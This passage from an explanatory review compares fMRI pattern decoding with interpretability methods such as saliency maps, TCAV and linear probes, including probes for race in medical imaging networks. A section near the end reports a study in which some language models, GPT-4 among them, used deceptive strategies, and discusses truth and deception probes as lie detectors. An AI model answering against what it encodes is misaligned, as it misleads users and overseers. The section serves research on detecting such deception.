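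The benefit of combining voxels depends on how the signal and the noise are arranged. If both voxels contained +s, subtraction would cancel the signal along with the noise, and the best weighted sum would be right only 57% of the time, no better than one voxel. If voxel 2 contained only noise, the difference would still be right 88% of the time. *Deconstructing multivariate decoding for the study of brain function* (Hebart and Baker, 2017) discusses a case like the last one, in which a decoder uses an uninformative voxel to cancel noise. The decoder's weights then don't show where the signal is, which is the problem Haufe's covariance correction addresses.

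### Faces, houses and shoes

Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001) made pattern analysis popular with *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*. They tested whether a brain region represents only the category it responds to most. They scanned six people who viewed faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and scrambled pictures. Each person completed 12 runs, and each run had one 24-second block per category.

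The researchers split the runs into even and odd halves and computed the pattern of responses to each category in each half. To test whether the patterns distinguished chairs from shoes, they correlated the chair pattern from the even runs with the chair and shoe patterns from the odd runs. They counted the comparison as correct if the chair-chair correlation was higher, which would happen half the time by chance.

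The patterns identified the category in 96% of these comparisons. Haxby and colleagues then removed every voxel that responded most strongly to either of the two categories being compared, and accuracy fell only to 94%. Scanner images are slightly blurred, so signals from the removed voxels could have leaked into their neighbours. When they removed the neighbours as well, which excluded 58% of the voxels on average, accuracy was still 92%.

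They also did the reverse and kept only the voxels that responded most to one kind of object. They could identify categories with 93% accuracy from the voxels that responded most to houses, 85% from those that responded most to cats, and 83% from those that responded most to faces. With the face voxels, accuracy was 99% for houses but 70% for shoes, which was not significantly better than chance. These voxels would appear as a face area on an activation map, although their pattern distinguishes houses from other categories almost perfectly.

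To test whether simple visual features such as average brightness could explain these results, Haxby and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people saw faces, houses and chairs both as photographs and as line drawings. Patterns from one format identified the category in the other with 96% accuracy, even without the voxels that responded most to either category.

Unlike in the two-voxel example, each voxel in this experiment carried some information by itself. Haxby and colleagues used a univariate test to select only voxels whose responses differed significantly between categories (p < 10⁻⁶). The pattern analysis added the information in small responses, whereas the usual reading of an activation map considered only the largest. The result therefore shows that information about categories is widespread, but not that it exists only in the joint pattern.

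Decoding also leaves open whether the brain uses the information. Brain damage can make people unable to recognise individual faces, which is hard to explain if every part of the region carries information about every category. Haxby and colleagues acknowledged this and noted that the damage in such cases tends to be large.

### Reading orientation from coarse voxels

Visual orientation was a harder test because the voxels seemed too coarse to carry the information. V1 contains neurons that respond most strongly to lines at particular angles. *Framing orientation selectivity* (de Lange and Ekman, 2018) explains that neurons tuned to the same angle are grouped in columns, next to columns tuned to other angles. In monkeys these columns are only 0.3–0.5 mm wide. A 3 mm voxel covers many of them, so one might expect it to respond equally to every angle.

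Kamitani and Tong (2005), in *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain*, suspected that the averaging was imperfect. If a voxel happened to include slightly more columns that responded most to vertical lines, it would respond slightly more to vertical stripes. They showed four people striped gratings at eight angles, 22.5° apart, for 16 seconds at a time. A linear decoder computed a weighted sum of the responses of 400 voxels from V1 and its neighbour V2 for each angle, then chose the angle with the largest sum. Each test used a run left out of the decoder's training.

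Single voxels had only weak preferences, but the decoder's root-mean-square error was 17.9°, 21.0°, 22.2° and 31.2° for the four people, compared with 52.8° for guessing among the eight angles. Two of the people returned 31 and 40 days later, and decoders trained on the first session did almost as well on the second, with errors of 18.9° and 21.7°. The voxels' preferences were therefore stable.

Kamitani and Tong also checked that the information came from the brain's processing rather than from the picture itself. They flashed each grating twice a second and moved the stripes to a new random position each time, so that no pixel was reliably darker for one angle than for another. A linear decoder failed to recover the angle from the pixels, but succeeded after the pictures were passed through simple filters that respond to oriented edges, followed by a threshold. In neural network terms,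 the pixels encode orientation, but it only becomes linearly decodable after a nonlinear step. Kamitani and Tong avoided nonlinear decoders because such a decoder could perform that step itself and find orientation in voxels that had no preference for any angle.

In another experiment, people viewed two overlaid gratings at right angles and attended to one of them. A decoder trained on brain responses to single gratings identified the attended one nearly 80% of the time. The image was the same whichever grating people attended to, so the difference in brain activity had to come from the viewer. The average response over all of V1 would not reveal which grating a person was attending to.

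### What drives orientation decoding?

Orientation can be decoded from V1, but researchers have disagreed for years about why. If Kamitani and Tong were right about the columns, pattern decoding would let fMRI detect structures several times smaller than a voxel. Their simulation supported this. They sampled 100,000 model columns with 100 coarse voxels, which they jittered slightly to imitate head movement. The decoder worked when the columns were slightly irregular, as they are in animals, but did poorly when they were perfectly regular.

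Freeman, Brouwer and colleagues (2011) proposed a simpler explanation in *Orientation Decoding Depends on Maps, Not Columns*. V1 is laid out like a map of the visual field, and they found that each part responds more to lines that point towards the centre of gaze. A grating that tilts to the left points towards the centre in the upper left and lower right of the visual field, so it produces stronger responses in the parts of V1 that represent those two quarters. A decoder could identify the grating's angle from this broad pattern without any signal from the columns. Freeman and colleagues concluded that the coarse map was necessary and sufficient for decoding.

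Kamitani and Tong had tested for such a radial preference. They divided the voxels into 16 sections by the direction they represented in the visual field and gave each section the same average response on every trial. The typical error rose only from 22.7° to 26.7°, which suggests that most of the information survived. However, Hebart and Baker point out that equalising an average response removes it completely only if all voxels are equally sensitive, which is almost never true. Some of the radial signal may therefore have remained.

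Other groups tried to cancel out the coarse map by choosing suitable pictures. Alink, Krugliak and colleagues (2013), in *fMRI orientation decoding in V1 does not require global maps*, used pairs of gratings tilted by equal amounts on either side of vertical or horizontal, and reached the conclusion in their title. *Local opposite orientation preferences in V1* (2017) describes another way, using two spirals whose lines run at 45° and −45° to the radial direction. The spirals are perpendicular to each other at every point, and neither is closer to radial, so a preference for radial lines shouldn't distinguish them.

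The edge of the picture also affects how voxels respond. In *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex* (2018), Roth, Heeger and Merriam, two of whom had worked on the 2011 study, built a model of V1 in which each simulated voxel added up its responses to all orientations equally. The voxels should have had no preference, but they reproduced the radial pattern because of the border of the ring-shaped grating. Where the stripes meet a border, the picture contains a mixture of orientations and stripe widths that depends on the angle between the stripes and the border. A voxel near the border can therefore respond differently to different gratings without being selective for orientation.

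Roth and colleagues then tested the model on people. They multiplied the gratings by one of two contrast patterns. The model predicted that one pattern would make voxels prefer radial lines and the other would make them prefer lines perpendicular to those. Decoders did well when trained and tested with the same contrast pattern, but scored below chance when tested with the other one, because the voxels' preferences had turned by about 90°. When Roth and colleagues shifted all the labels by 90°, accuracy returned almost to its original level. The decoders had mostly learned how the gratings interacted with the contrast pattern, although the researchers could not rule out some other information about orientation.

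Kamitani and Tong had also shown their gratings in a ring. They chose voxels corresponding to a slightly narrower ring to avoid the edges, but a voxel can respond to an area that extends past that margin.

The most recent of these studies, *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1* (Roth, Kay and Merriam, 2022), suggests that a coarse preference exists even after allowing for edges. It analysed scans of eight people who had each viewed 9,000–10,000 photographs, and compared two models that could account for edges, only one of which had orientation preferences. Both explained about 3% of the variance in held-out data on average, and the simpler model had the slightly higher median. Adding orientation preferences helped only in voxels with a strong, clean signal. The preferred angle changed smoothly across V1 and was roughly radial, not scattered from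 voxel to voxel as the column hypothesis would predict.

This is good evidence for a coarse map, and Roth and colleagues present it as settling the debate. But the columns could still make a smaller contribution, which the experiments with balanced gratings were designed to isolate. The high accuracy reported in 2005 has held up, though the explanation for it has changed at least twice.

### Activation and information

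Researchers who compare an activation map with a decoding result are usually changing several things at once. Hebart and Baker list six differences:

| | Univariate activation analysis | Multivariate decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Voxels | Tested one at a time | Analysed jointly |
| Signs within a region | Assumed to be the same | Free to differ between voxels |
| Direction of the effect | Matters: more or less active | Usually ignored |
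| Model | Predicts responses from conditions (encoding) | Predicts conditions from responses (decoding) |
| Estimation | Fits all the data | Predicts data left out of the fit |
| Quantity of interest | Amount of activation | Information about the condition |

They argue that only two of these produce the benefits that led people to adopt decoding. Analysing voxels jointly makes the method more sensitive, as in the two-voxel example. Testing for information instead of activation, when combined with joint analysis, lets researchers detect distributed codes. The other four come with the standard tools and could be changed separately.

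Their example of the last row is a region that responds to faces, stripes, scrambled pictures and even a blank screen, but not to objects. On an activation map, the region seems to represent everything except objects. In terms of information, it is a perfect object detector, because it is inactive only when an object is present. This difference would arise even with a single voxel, so it doesn't come from combining voxels.

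A searchlight analysis maps information across the whole brain. The researcher trains and tests a decoder on a small sphere of voxels, records the accuracy at the centre of the sphere and moves on to the next position. *The PyMVPA BIDS-App* (2023) describes software for such analyses and demonstrates one on scans of people watching the film *Forrest Gump*, to study happiness and sadness. A searchlight map looks like an activation map, but its colours show decoding accuracy. It needs careful interpretation because a single informative voxel raises the accuracy of every sphere that contains it. A sphere with a radius of three voxels contains 123 voxels, so one informative voxel can produce a blob of 123.

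### What a high accuracy can hide

Because decoding ignores the direction of an effect, it can pick up differences between people that an activation analysis would average away. Suppose ten people apply two rules, A and B, and a region responds to mental effort but not to the rules themselves. Five people find A harder and five find B harder. In each person, the harder rule raises the region's response by one standard deviation of the noise. The average difference between A and B across the group is zero, so the activation map correctly shows nothing. But a decoder trained separately for each person can use the difference in effort. Its accuracy will be about Φ(0.5) = 69% for each person and for the group on average, so the region seems to encode the rules.

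The same problem makes a common precaution ineffective. Researchers often have half the participants press the left button for A and the other half press the right, so that the effect of the button cancels in the group average, but decoding accuracies above chance don't cancel when they are averaged.

A decoder can also succeed when the average responses to two conditions are identical. Suppose the responses to conditions A and B both have a mean of zero, but the standard deviation is 1 for A and 3 for B. A decoder that labels responses above 1.5 as B and those below as A is right on 93% of A trials and 31% of B trials, or 62% overall. Hebart and Baker, citing Davis and colleagues (2014), note that such a difference in variability may come from the design of the experiment. For instance, a condition with fewer trials has noisier estimates, which a decoder can exploit even if the brain responds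 identically to both conditions.

High accuracy doesn't show that the code is distributed either. A decoder can succeed because one voxel is highly informative, which a researcher can check by testing that voxel alone. It can also succeed when every voxel responds to a single quantity, such as attention, but with a different strength. If three voxels respond at 1, 2 and 3 times the level of attention, their pattern changes with that level but carries no other information.

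Haxby and colleagues' data are hard to explain by a single quantity that all the voxels follow. They subtracted each voxel's average response across categories and compared the resulting patterns by correlation, which ignores a pattern's overall size. A single quantity would therefore produce only two distinguishable patterns, one for categories above the average and its mirror image for those below. At best, the eight categories would split evenly, putting 16 of the 28 pairs on opposite sides. The method could identify those pairs perfectly but would have to guess on the other 12, so its expected accuracy would be at most (16 + 6)/28 = 79%, compared with the measured 96%.

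Accuracy is also a poor measure of effect size. In the two-voxel example, decoding from voxel 1 alone is correct on 57% of single trials. Averaging 16 trials with independent noise before decoding cuts the noise to a quarter and raises the accuracy to 75%, although the voxel's response to faces and houses is unchanged. Hebart and Baker therefore advise against comparing accuracies between studies that process their data differently.

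They also describe a 2006 competition in which accuracy was the only goal. Teams used fMRI data to predict how people had rated segments of films. The winners were data scientists who acknowledged knowing little about the brain. Many of the voxels behind their predictions were in the brain's fluid-filled ventricles and other areas associated with noise from the body. The decoder may have relied on head movements and changes in physiological noise that accompanied the films. The following year's competition had a separate prize for contributions to neuroscience.

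### How close is the analogy to saliency maps?

Activation maps and saliency maps both colour in locations, but they measure different things. In an artificial network, the closest equivalent of an activation map is a unit-by-unit analysis, in which a researcher compares each unit's average activation for two kinds of input, such as dogs and cats.

| | fMRI activation map | Unit-by-unit analysis | Saliency map |
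|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Voxels | Units in a layer | Pixels or tokens |
| Data | Many trials per condition | Many inputs of each kind | One input |
| Score | Difference in average response | Difference in average activation | Estimated influence on an output |
| Labels | Conditions | Kinds of input | None |

The two-voxel example also applies to analyzing a network one unit at a time. Let x₁ and x₂ be hidden units, let s be +0.5 for dogs and −0.5 for cats, and let n be the contrast of the photograph. The network computes its activations without random noise, but contrast varies from one photograph to the next and hides s in each unit, just as breathing hides it in each voxel. A linear probe can subtract one unit from the other to remove the effect of contrast. The earlier network with inputs a and b is another example, because its hidden units fully reveal b only in combination.

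A gradient map can detect s when the network uses it, because the gradient is computed from the whole network and so takes account of how units combine. Suppose the network's output is x₁ − x₂. The gradient with respect to the hidden units is (1, −1), so a map of that layer gives both units high scores, although each one is nearly useless on its own for telling dogs from cats. A map of the pixels would follow the computation back through both units to the parts of the photograph that determine s. If the output is x₁ + x₂ instead, the pixel map leaves s out, just as it left out b in the earlier network, because s has no effect on the output. An activation map would miss s whatever the rest of the brain did with the signal, because it tests each location separately.

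Grad-CAM seems closer to averaging voxels, because in ResNet-50 it turns the 2,048 activations at each position into a single score. But it first weights each feature map by its influence on the class score. If two feature maps carry s with opposite signs and have equal weights, s cancels out. In networks like ResNet-50, s then has no effect on that class score either, because the network computes the score by averaging each feature map and taking a weighted sum. Averaging voxels, by contrast, can discard a signal that the brain relies on, because the researcher chooses the average without knowing how the brain uses the voxels' activity.

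In brain imaging, a better counterpart to the saliency map is the population receptive field, which Roth and colleagues used in both of their studies. It is the part of the visual field that drives a given voxel, so like a saliency map, it links places in the input to a response. Researchers estimate it from many pictures, while a saliency map describes only one. Nobody would expect a receptive field to reveal which category or orientation a voxel's neighbours jointly encode, and pattern decoding did not replace it. In the 2018 study, Roth and colleagues used receptive fields to predict each voxel's preferred orientation from their model of V1.

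The history of brain imaging is therefore direct evidence for preferring probes to unit-by-unit tests. It offers at most an analogy for preferring probes to saliency maps. Evidence for that preference has to come from experiments that apply both methods to the same artificial network.

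## Where have probes found what heatmaps did not show?

Few studies use a probe and a saliency map to answer the same question about the same network. The most direct comparison used photographs with captions. A method built on linear probes tracked whether the networks relied on the picture or the caption, while people who looked at saliency maps did little better than chance. Studies of medical images provide less direct evidence. Probes can recover a patient's race or sex from networks that output only diagnoses, but these studies mostly apply heatmaps and probes to different networks.

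### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, turned the linear probe into a test of what a network's output depends on. To study stripes, for example, a researcher collects a set of photographs of striped objects and a set of random photographs. The researcher records one layer's activations for both sets and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The classifier's weight vector is perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets and points towards the striped one. The concept activation vector, v, is this weight vector scaled to length 1.

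The next step measures how the score for a class, such as "zebra", changes when the activations move a little way along v. If h is the layer's activation vector for one image and S(h) is the zebra score, the sensitivity to stripes is

∇S(h) · v

The sensitivity is the dot product of v and the gradient ∇S(h), which lists the derivative of the zebra score with respect to each activation in the layer. A positive sensitivity means a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors") is the share of zebra photographs with positive sensitivity. A gradient saliency map also uses derivatives of the class score, but it takes them with respect to pixels and gives one number per pixel instead of one per concept.

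The earlier network with inputs a and b shows what the gradient adds to a probe. Its hidden units compute a + b and a − b, and its output is their sum, 2a. A probe for b has weights in the direction (1, −1) and is always right. The gradient of the output with respect to the hidden units is (1, 1), so the sensitivity to b is (1 − 1)/√2 = 0. For a, the probe's direction is (1, 1) and the sensitivity is (1 + 1)/√2 = √2. Probes detect both inputs, but only a has a sensitivity above zero, because the output does not depend on b.

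Even photographs with nothing in common produce a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and keep a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5. In the small network, a probe for b trained on noisy data would tilt slightly to one side of (1, −1). The sensitivity would then be slightly positive for all inputs or slightly negative for all of them. Since the TCAV score counts only signs, it would be 1 in about half of the training runs and 0 in the rest. A single run could therefore suggest that the output always depends on b, but the average would be about 0.5, which correctly gives no evidence that it does.

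### Captioned photographs

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks for which they had an independent estimate of the right answer. They wrote a caption inside each photograph of a zebra, cab or cucumber, such as the word "cab" at the bottom of a photograph of a cab. They then trained four networks on versions of this dataset that differed in how often the caption was wrong. At a noise level of 0%, every caption matched its photograph. At 30%, each caption had a 30% chance of being a random word, such as "rabbit". At 100%, every caption was a random word, so the captions could not help a network identify the class.

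Each network could learn to use the object, the caption or both. To estimate which it used, the researchers tested it on photographs without captions. Accuracy would stay high if the object alone was enough and fall if the network needed the caption.

The researchers then trained two vectors for TCAV, one for the object and one for the caption. They trained the object vector on photographs of each class, and the caption vector on captioned images in which they had randomly shuffled all the other pixels so that only the word was legible.

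The TCAV scores closely followed accuracy on the caption-free photographs. For cabs, the networks relied more on the object than on the caption at every noise level, and the object's TCAV score was always high. For cucumbers, the networks trained with less reliable captions were more accurate on the caption-free photographs, and the object's TCAV score rose with their accuracy.

Kim and colleagues then asked 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge the same thing from saliency maps. They used integrated gradients and SmoothGrad to make maps for the networks trained at 0% and 100% noise. Each person completed six tasks about one network, covering three classes and both map methods. In each task, the person saw four images with their maps, then rated the importance of the object and of the caption on ten-point scales.

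People shown saliency maps correctly identified whether the object or the caption mattered more to the network only 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. In more than half of the conditions, their ratings showed no significant difference between the two or favoured the less important one. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one kind of map led people to the correct answer, the other did not, so neither was the better choice. For cabs with 0% caption noise, people thought the caption mattered more, although the network relied more on the object. At 100% noise they saw no difference, although the captions were random words.

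The result is striking because the caption and the object occupy different parts of the image, so a map could answer the question by showing where the evidence was, without showing which property of that location mattered. Either the maps were inaccurate or people could not read them well enough to compare two regions.

The comparison somewhat favored TCAV, which produced a number, while people had to estimate importance from the maps by eye. Using a computer to add up the map's scores inside and outside the caption might have done better than 52%. Caption-free accuracy is also an imperfect standard, because a network that uses both the object and the caption may do well without the caption and still depend on it when it is there. This problem matters little at 100% noise, where the caption could not predict the class.

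TCAV is also more than a linear probe, because it combines the probe's direction with a gradient to test whether the cab score depends on the caption. A probe by itself could have shown only that a layer encodes the caption. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the combination but weaker evidence for probes alone. The dog-breed study by Adebayo and colleagues gives the combination some support, because TCAV made warned users more sceptical of a defective classifier than SmoothGrad maps did.

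Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to two image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception v3, using concepts that were not among the networks' classes. Some results were expected, such as the importance of stripes for zebras and red for fire engines. Others suggested bias, with the concept "female" highly relevant to the class "apron" and the class "ping-pong ball" sensitive to a concept defined by race. A heatmap that highlighted the person wearing an apron would not show whether the person's sex, posture or clothing mattered. These results are weaker evidence than those from the captioned photographs, because there was no known correct answer to check them against.

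TCAV helped explain an error in a network that graded photographs of the retina from 0 to 4 for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can threaten sight. The network often graded mild cases (level 1) as moderate (level 2). TCAV showed that the level 1 score was sensitive to a type of aneurysm more typical of level 2, and the doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight. A heatmap might have marked them too, since aneurysms have a location, but TCAV had the advantage of giving one score for the whole class, so nobody had to inspect maps one by one.

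### Heatmaps of networks that predict race

Heatmaps for race prediction are hard to interpret because radiologists know of no reliable sign of race in an X-ray. Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2022) used three large collections of chest X-rays to train networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. AUROCs ranged from 0.91 to 0.99, including in tests on images from other hospitals. Obvious explanations did not account for this performance. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55, and a model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65.

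These networks output race, so their accuracy is not a probing result. The experiment tested heatmaps under favourable conditions, because race was the output they had to explain. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the same study, reports that radiologists and other team members inspected Grad-CAM maps for chest X-rays, CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of the hand and neck. They found no consistent anatomical location and no structure that seemed particularly important.

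The maps may have been diffuse because the information was. The preprint tested a network trained on whole chest X-rays on altered versions of the images, with these AUROCs:

| Test images | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole X-ray | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Region marked by the heatmap hidden | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everything except the lungs | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Lungs only | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

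The 2022 article reports AUROCs of at least 0.67 after hiding the marked region. In both versions, the network could still predict race well above chance from the rest of the image.

The researchers also divided each X-ray into a 3 × 3 grid, blanked out one square and trained a new network on the altered images. The AUROC for telling White patients from the others was 0.90 or 0.91 whichever square they removed. Networks trained on a single square reached 0.87 or 0.88 with any square from the top row, but only 0.60 with the bottom middle square.

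In the grid experiment, the researchers retrained the network after removing part of the image. A retrained network can learn to use whatever is left, so the experiment shows that no single square is necessary for predicting race. The researchers did not retrain the network when they hid the region marked by the heatmap, and its AUROC for Black patients fell from 0.94 to 0.79. This suggests that the network did depend on the region, although part of the drop may have occurred because it had not been trained on images with a masked rectangle. The Grad-CAM maps therefore probably marked pixels that mattered, but the radiologists could not tell from those pixels what the network was responding to.

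Finer patterns may be part of the answer. Gichoya and colleagues filtered out the coarse structure of the X-rays and trained networks on the remaining fine detail. The networks still predicted race well, even from images that the radiologists on the team could no longer recognise as X-rays. If the relevant signal is a texture spread over much of the image, a heatmap can show its location accurately but explain very little.

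Whether a heatmap finds the relevant region also depends on the attribution method. *Interpretability of AI race detection model in medical imaging with saliency methods* (Konate, Lebrat and colleagues, 2025) applied eight methods to networks that predict race from chest X-rays. It tested whether the marked region alone was enough to predict race and whether removing it misled the network. When the marked region covered 30% of the image, only RISE passed both tests. RISE hides random parts of an image many times and records how the output changes, so it doesn't depend on gradients. Its success suggests that some of the other maps failed because they were inaccurate, which a better attribution method can fix. Even an accurate map doesn't identify which property of the region the network uses, and Konate and colleagues warn that the network may sometimes use low-level image features.

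Heatmaps did point to something recognisable in heart scans. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025) trained networks to predict from heart MRI scans whether patients were Black or White. Grad-CAM highlighted areas outside the heart, such as fat under the skin and image artefacts. As a check, the researchers removed the heart from the images, and accuracy stayed high. It fell when they cropped the images tightly around the heart.

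The same study found that logistic regression could predict race from the internal representations of images in a segmentation network, which outlines parts of the heart and does not output race. The probe showed that information about race was present, and the heatmaps suggested that it came from the fat and the artefacts, which the probe alone would not have identified.

### Probes on networks that detect disease

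Probes have a clear advantage over heatmaps in testing whether a network that outputs only diagnoses also encodes race. Banerjee and colleagues trained a network to detect 14 conditions in chest X-rays, froze it and replaced its final layer with a linear probe that predicted race from the activations just before the output. The probe's AUROC was 0.80 for Asian, 0.86 for Black and 0.84 for White patients. Probing a network trained to identify individual patients from their X-rays gave similar AUROCs, from 0.83 to 0.90. These probing results appear in the preprint but not among the experiments listed in the 2022 article.

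The preprint's heatmaps explain the networks that predict race, not the disease network, so they can't be compared directly with the probe. But a heatmap of the disease network would explain a disease score. At best, it could highlight the relevant pixels without showing that they were relevant because of race, so the probe provides information that the heatmap cannot.

Other studies have found demographic information in many medical networks. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) trained separate networks for four chest X-ray tasks, an eye disease and skin images. It then froze each network and trained a new output layer to predict patients' age, race and sex. The activations just before the original output contained significant information about these characteristics across the tasks and image types.

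A probe can also detect properties that a person looking at the image would miss. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) trained a logistic-regression probe to predict sex, age and race from a frozen foundation model, a large network trained on broad data for reuse in many tasks. Three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience of chest imaging, judged the same characteristics from 480 X-rays. The study concludes that the model encodes more about these characteristics than humans can detect. The comparison favoured the probe, because it learned from labelled examples and the radiologists had no practice at the task. But radiologists also lack that practice when they look at heatmaps. A map that highlights the right part of an X-ray will not help them if they cannot recognise what is in it.

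*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) examined what such probes can establish about networks that detect disease, using the same patients and the same training and test split as Gichoya and colleagues. Its main objection is that a disease score and a prediction of race can use the same activations with different weights. For example, in the earlier network with inputs a and b, reading either input uses both hidden units, but information about b is irrelevant to a.

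A probe for race would also succeed if the disease score and race depended on nearly the same weighted sum, and the disease score would then almost certainly depend on race. Because the probe works in both situations, its accuracy does not distinguish a harmless network from a biased one. Glocker and colleagues conclude that retraining the final layer cannot by itself establish whether a network uses race for its diagnoses.

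Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured encoding and linear use separately on 230,697 X-rays from 60,518 patients. They trained linear probes on the activations of frozen networks to predict 24 patient characteristics, and linear classifiers on the same activations to detect ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs.

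To see whether a finding depended on a characteristic, they removed the part of each activation that a linear regression could predict from it. For sex, this roughly means shifting the activations so that men and women have the same average on every unit. They then retrained the classifier and measured how much its AUROC fell.

| Characteristic | AUROC of the probe | Average fall in AUROC for findings after removal |
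|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest characteristic to decode, but removing it made almost no difference. Removing heart failure, which was harder to decode, had at least 18 times the effect. The strength of the association between a characteristic and a finding among the patients best predicted the size of the fall after removal, and explained about half of the variation across 1,440 combinations of characteristic, finding and network.

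A linear probe easily recovers sex from these classifiers' activations, but an accurate heatmap of a disease score should therefore show almost nothing about sex. Both results are correct, because the score barely depends on the part of the activations that the probe reads.

However, the removal only eliminated information that a linear probe could decode. A small neural network could still decode sex (AUROC 0.97) and race (AUROC 0.91) from the remaining activations. A disease classifier that combined activations nonlinearly might be able to use that information.

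The 2026 study's figure for race is an average over six networks, whose AUROCs ranged from 0.71 to 0.90. Four of the six were trained on everyday images rather than X-rays, so race was decodable to some degree even from networks that had never been trained to detect disease. Decoding race from a disease-detection network therefore doesn't show that learning to detect disease made the network encode race.

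### True and false statements

All the comparisons above concern images. For language models, the closest counterpart to race in an X-ray may be the truth of a statement, because no single word makes a statement true or false. In "Paris is in Japan", neither "Paris" nor "Japan" is false on its own. A researcher can train a linear probe for truth on statements labelled true or false.

A token heatmap of the same statement could show which words affected the model's answer. If the model labeled "Paris is not in Japan" false and "not" scored near zero, the model had probably failed to use the negation. A probe's single number would not show the cause of that mistake. But the heatmap would not show whether the model had encoded the statement as true, apart from the answer it gave. Integrated gradients, for example, would only divide the change in the answer's score among the words.

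The difference matters when a model gives an answer that conflicts with what it encodes. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2024 study by Hagendorff in which some of the larger language models, including GPT-4, used deceptive strategies in scenarios such as a burglar asking an agent for information. Suppose a hidden unit t is +1 when a statement is true and −1 when it is false, and another unit i is +1 when the prompt asks for honesty and −1 when it asks for a lie. The model answers "true" when t × i is positive.

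| t | i | Answer | Size of the gradient for t and i |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | "true" | 1, 1 |
| −1 | +1 | "false" | 1, 1 |
| +1 | −1 | "false" | 1, 1 |
| −1 | −1 | "true" | 1, 1 |

The first and last rows have the same answer and gradient sizes, although the first answer is honest and the last is a lie. A probe for t can tell them apart. The signs of the gradients would also differ, because the derivative with respect to i is t, but token heatmaps often discard signs. To use the sign, a researcher would also need to know which direction in the activations represents i, and probes are used to find such directions.

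This example assumes that the probe detects whether a statement is true, which is hard to guarantee. If the training set contains only statements that a city is in a country, and none with "not", then a statement is true exactly when the city is in the country named. The probe may therefore learn to detect whether the city is in that country, rather than whether the statement is true. These differ for statements with "not", which are true when the city isn't in the country named.

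Such a probe could have an AUROC of 1 on plain statements about cities it had never seen. On statements with "not", its AUROC would be 0, because it would rank every false statement above every true one. For example, it would score "Paris is not in France" as true and "Paris is not in Japan" as false. Testing on held-out plain statements about cities would not reveal this error, so a truth probe also needs testing on negated statements and on other subjects.

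A probe for deception can fail in a similar way. If every deceptive example in the training set includes an instruction to lie and no honest example does, the probe can succeed by detecting the instruction. It might then miss a model that lies without being told to, which is when a lie detector would be most useful.

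## How do we know the probe is reading the network?

High accuracy on held-out examples shows that a probe has found a pattern linking the activations to the labels, but that pattern may have little to do with what the network learned. The probe may have learned the task itself, or the property may be just as easy to decode from an untrained network. The labels may also correlate with something simpler, as when every deceptive example contains an instruction to lie. Ruling out each of these explanations requires a different control.

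### Memorised words

Suppose a probe labels each word in a sentence with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech. A probe that can identify a word from its activation vector could therefore memorise each word's part of speech and score well even if the network had computed nothing about grammar. Testing on held-out sentences doesn't reveal this, because common words appear in both the training and test sentences.

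Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes can memorise a list of words and their tags. They gave each distinct word a fixed random tag, so if "dog" got the adverb tag, every occurrence of "dog" counted as an adverb. Knowing grammar doesn't help with this control task, so a probe has to memorise the tag for each word. If they had drawn a new tag for every occurrence, no probe could have predicted the tags in new sentences, and the task couldn't have shown which probes memorise.

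Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, using 45 part-of-speech tags:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
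| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags but differ greatly in how well they memorise. The linear probe has about 46,000 weights, one for each pairing of a tag with one of ELMo's 1,024 activations. The probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units has about 1.07 million. The extra weights raised accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. The linear probe still got 71.2% of the random tags right, so it can also memorise, though less well than the larger probe.

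Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to limit a probe, but it lowered the selectivity of the largest probe from 4.2 to 3.4. Using far fewer hidden units or training on fewer sentences worked better. When the task was instead to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real labels and 93.0% on the random ones.

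Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which may explain the slightly higher accuracy there.

The control task is based on the assumption that only the probe can learn the random tags. But a random tag depends on the word, and the activations encode the word, so the network contributes to the control score too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a method that prompts the language model for the tag instead of training a separate classifier. The method reached 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had indicated it was the most selective.

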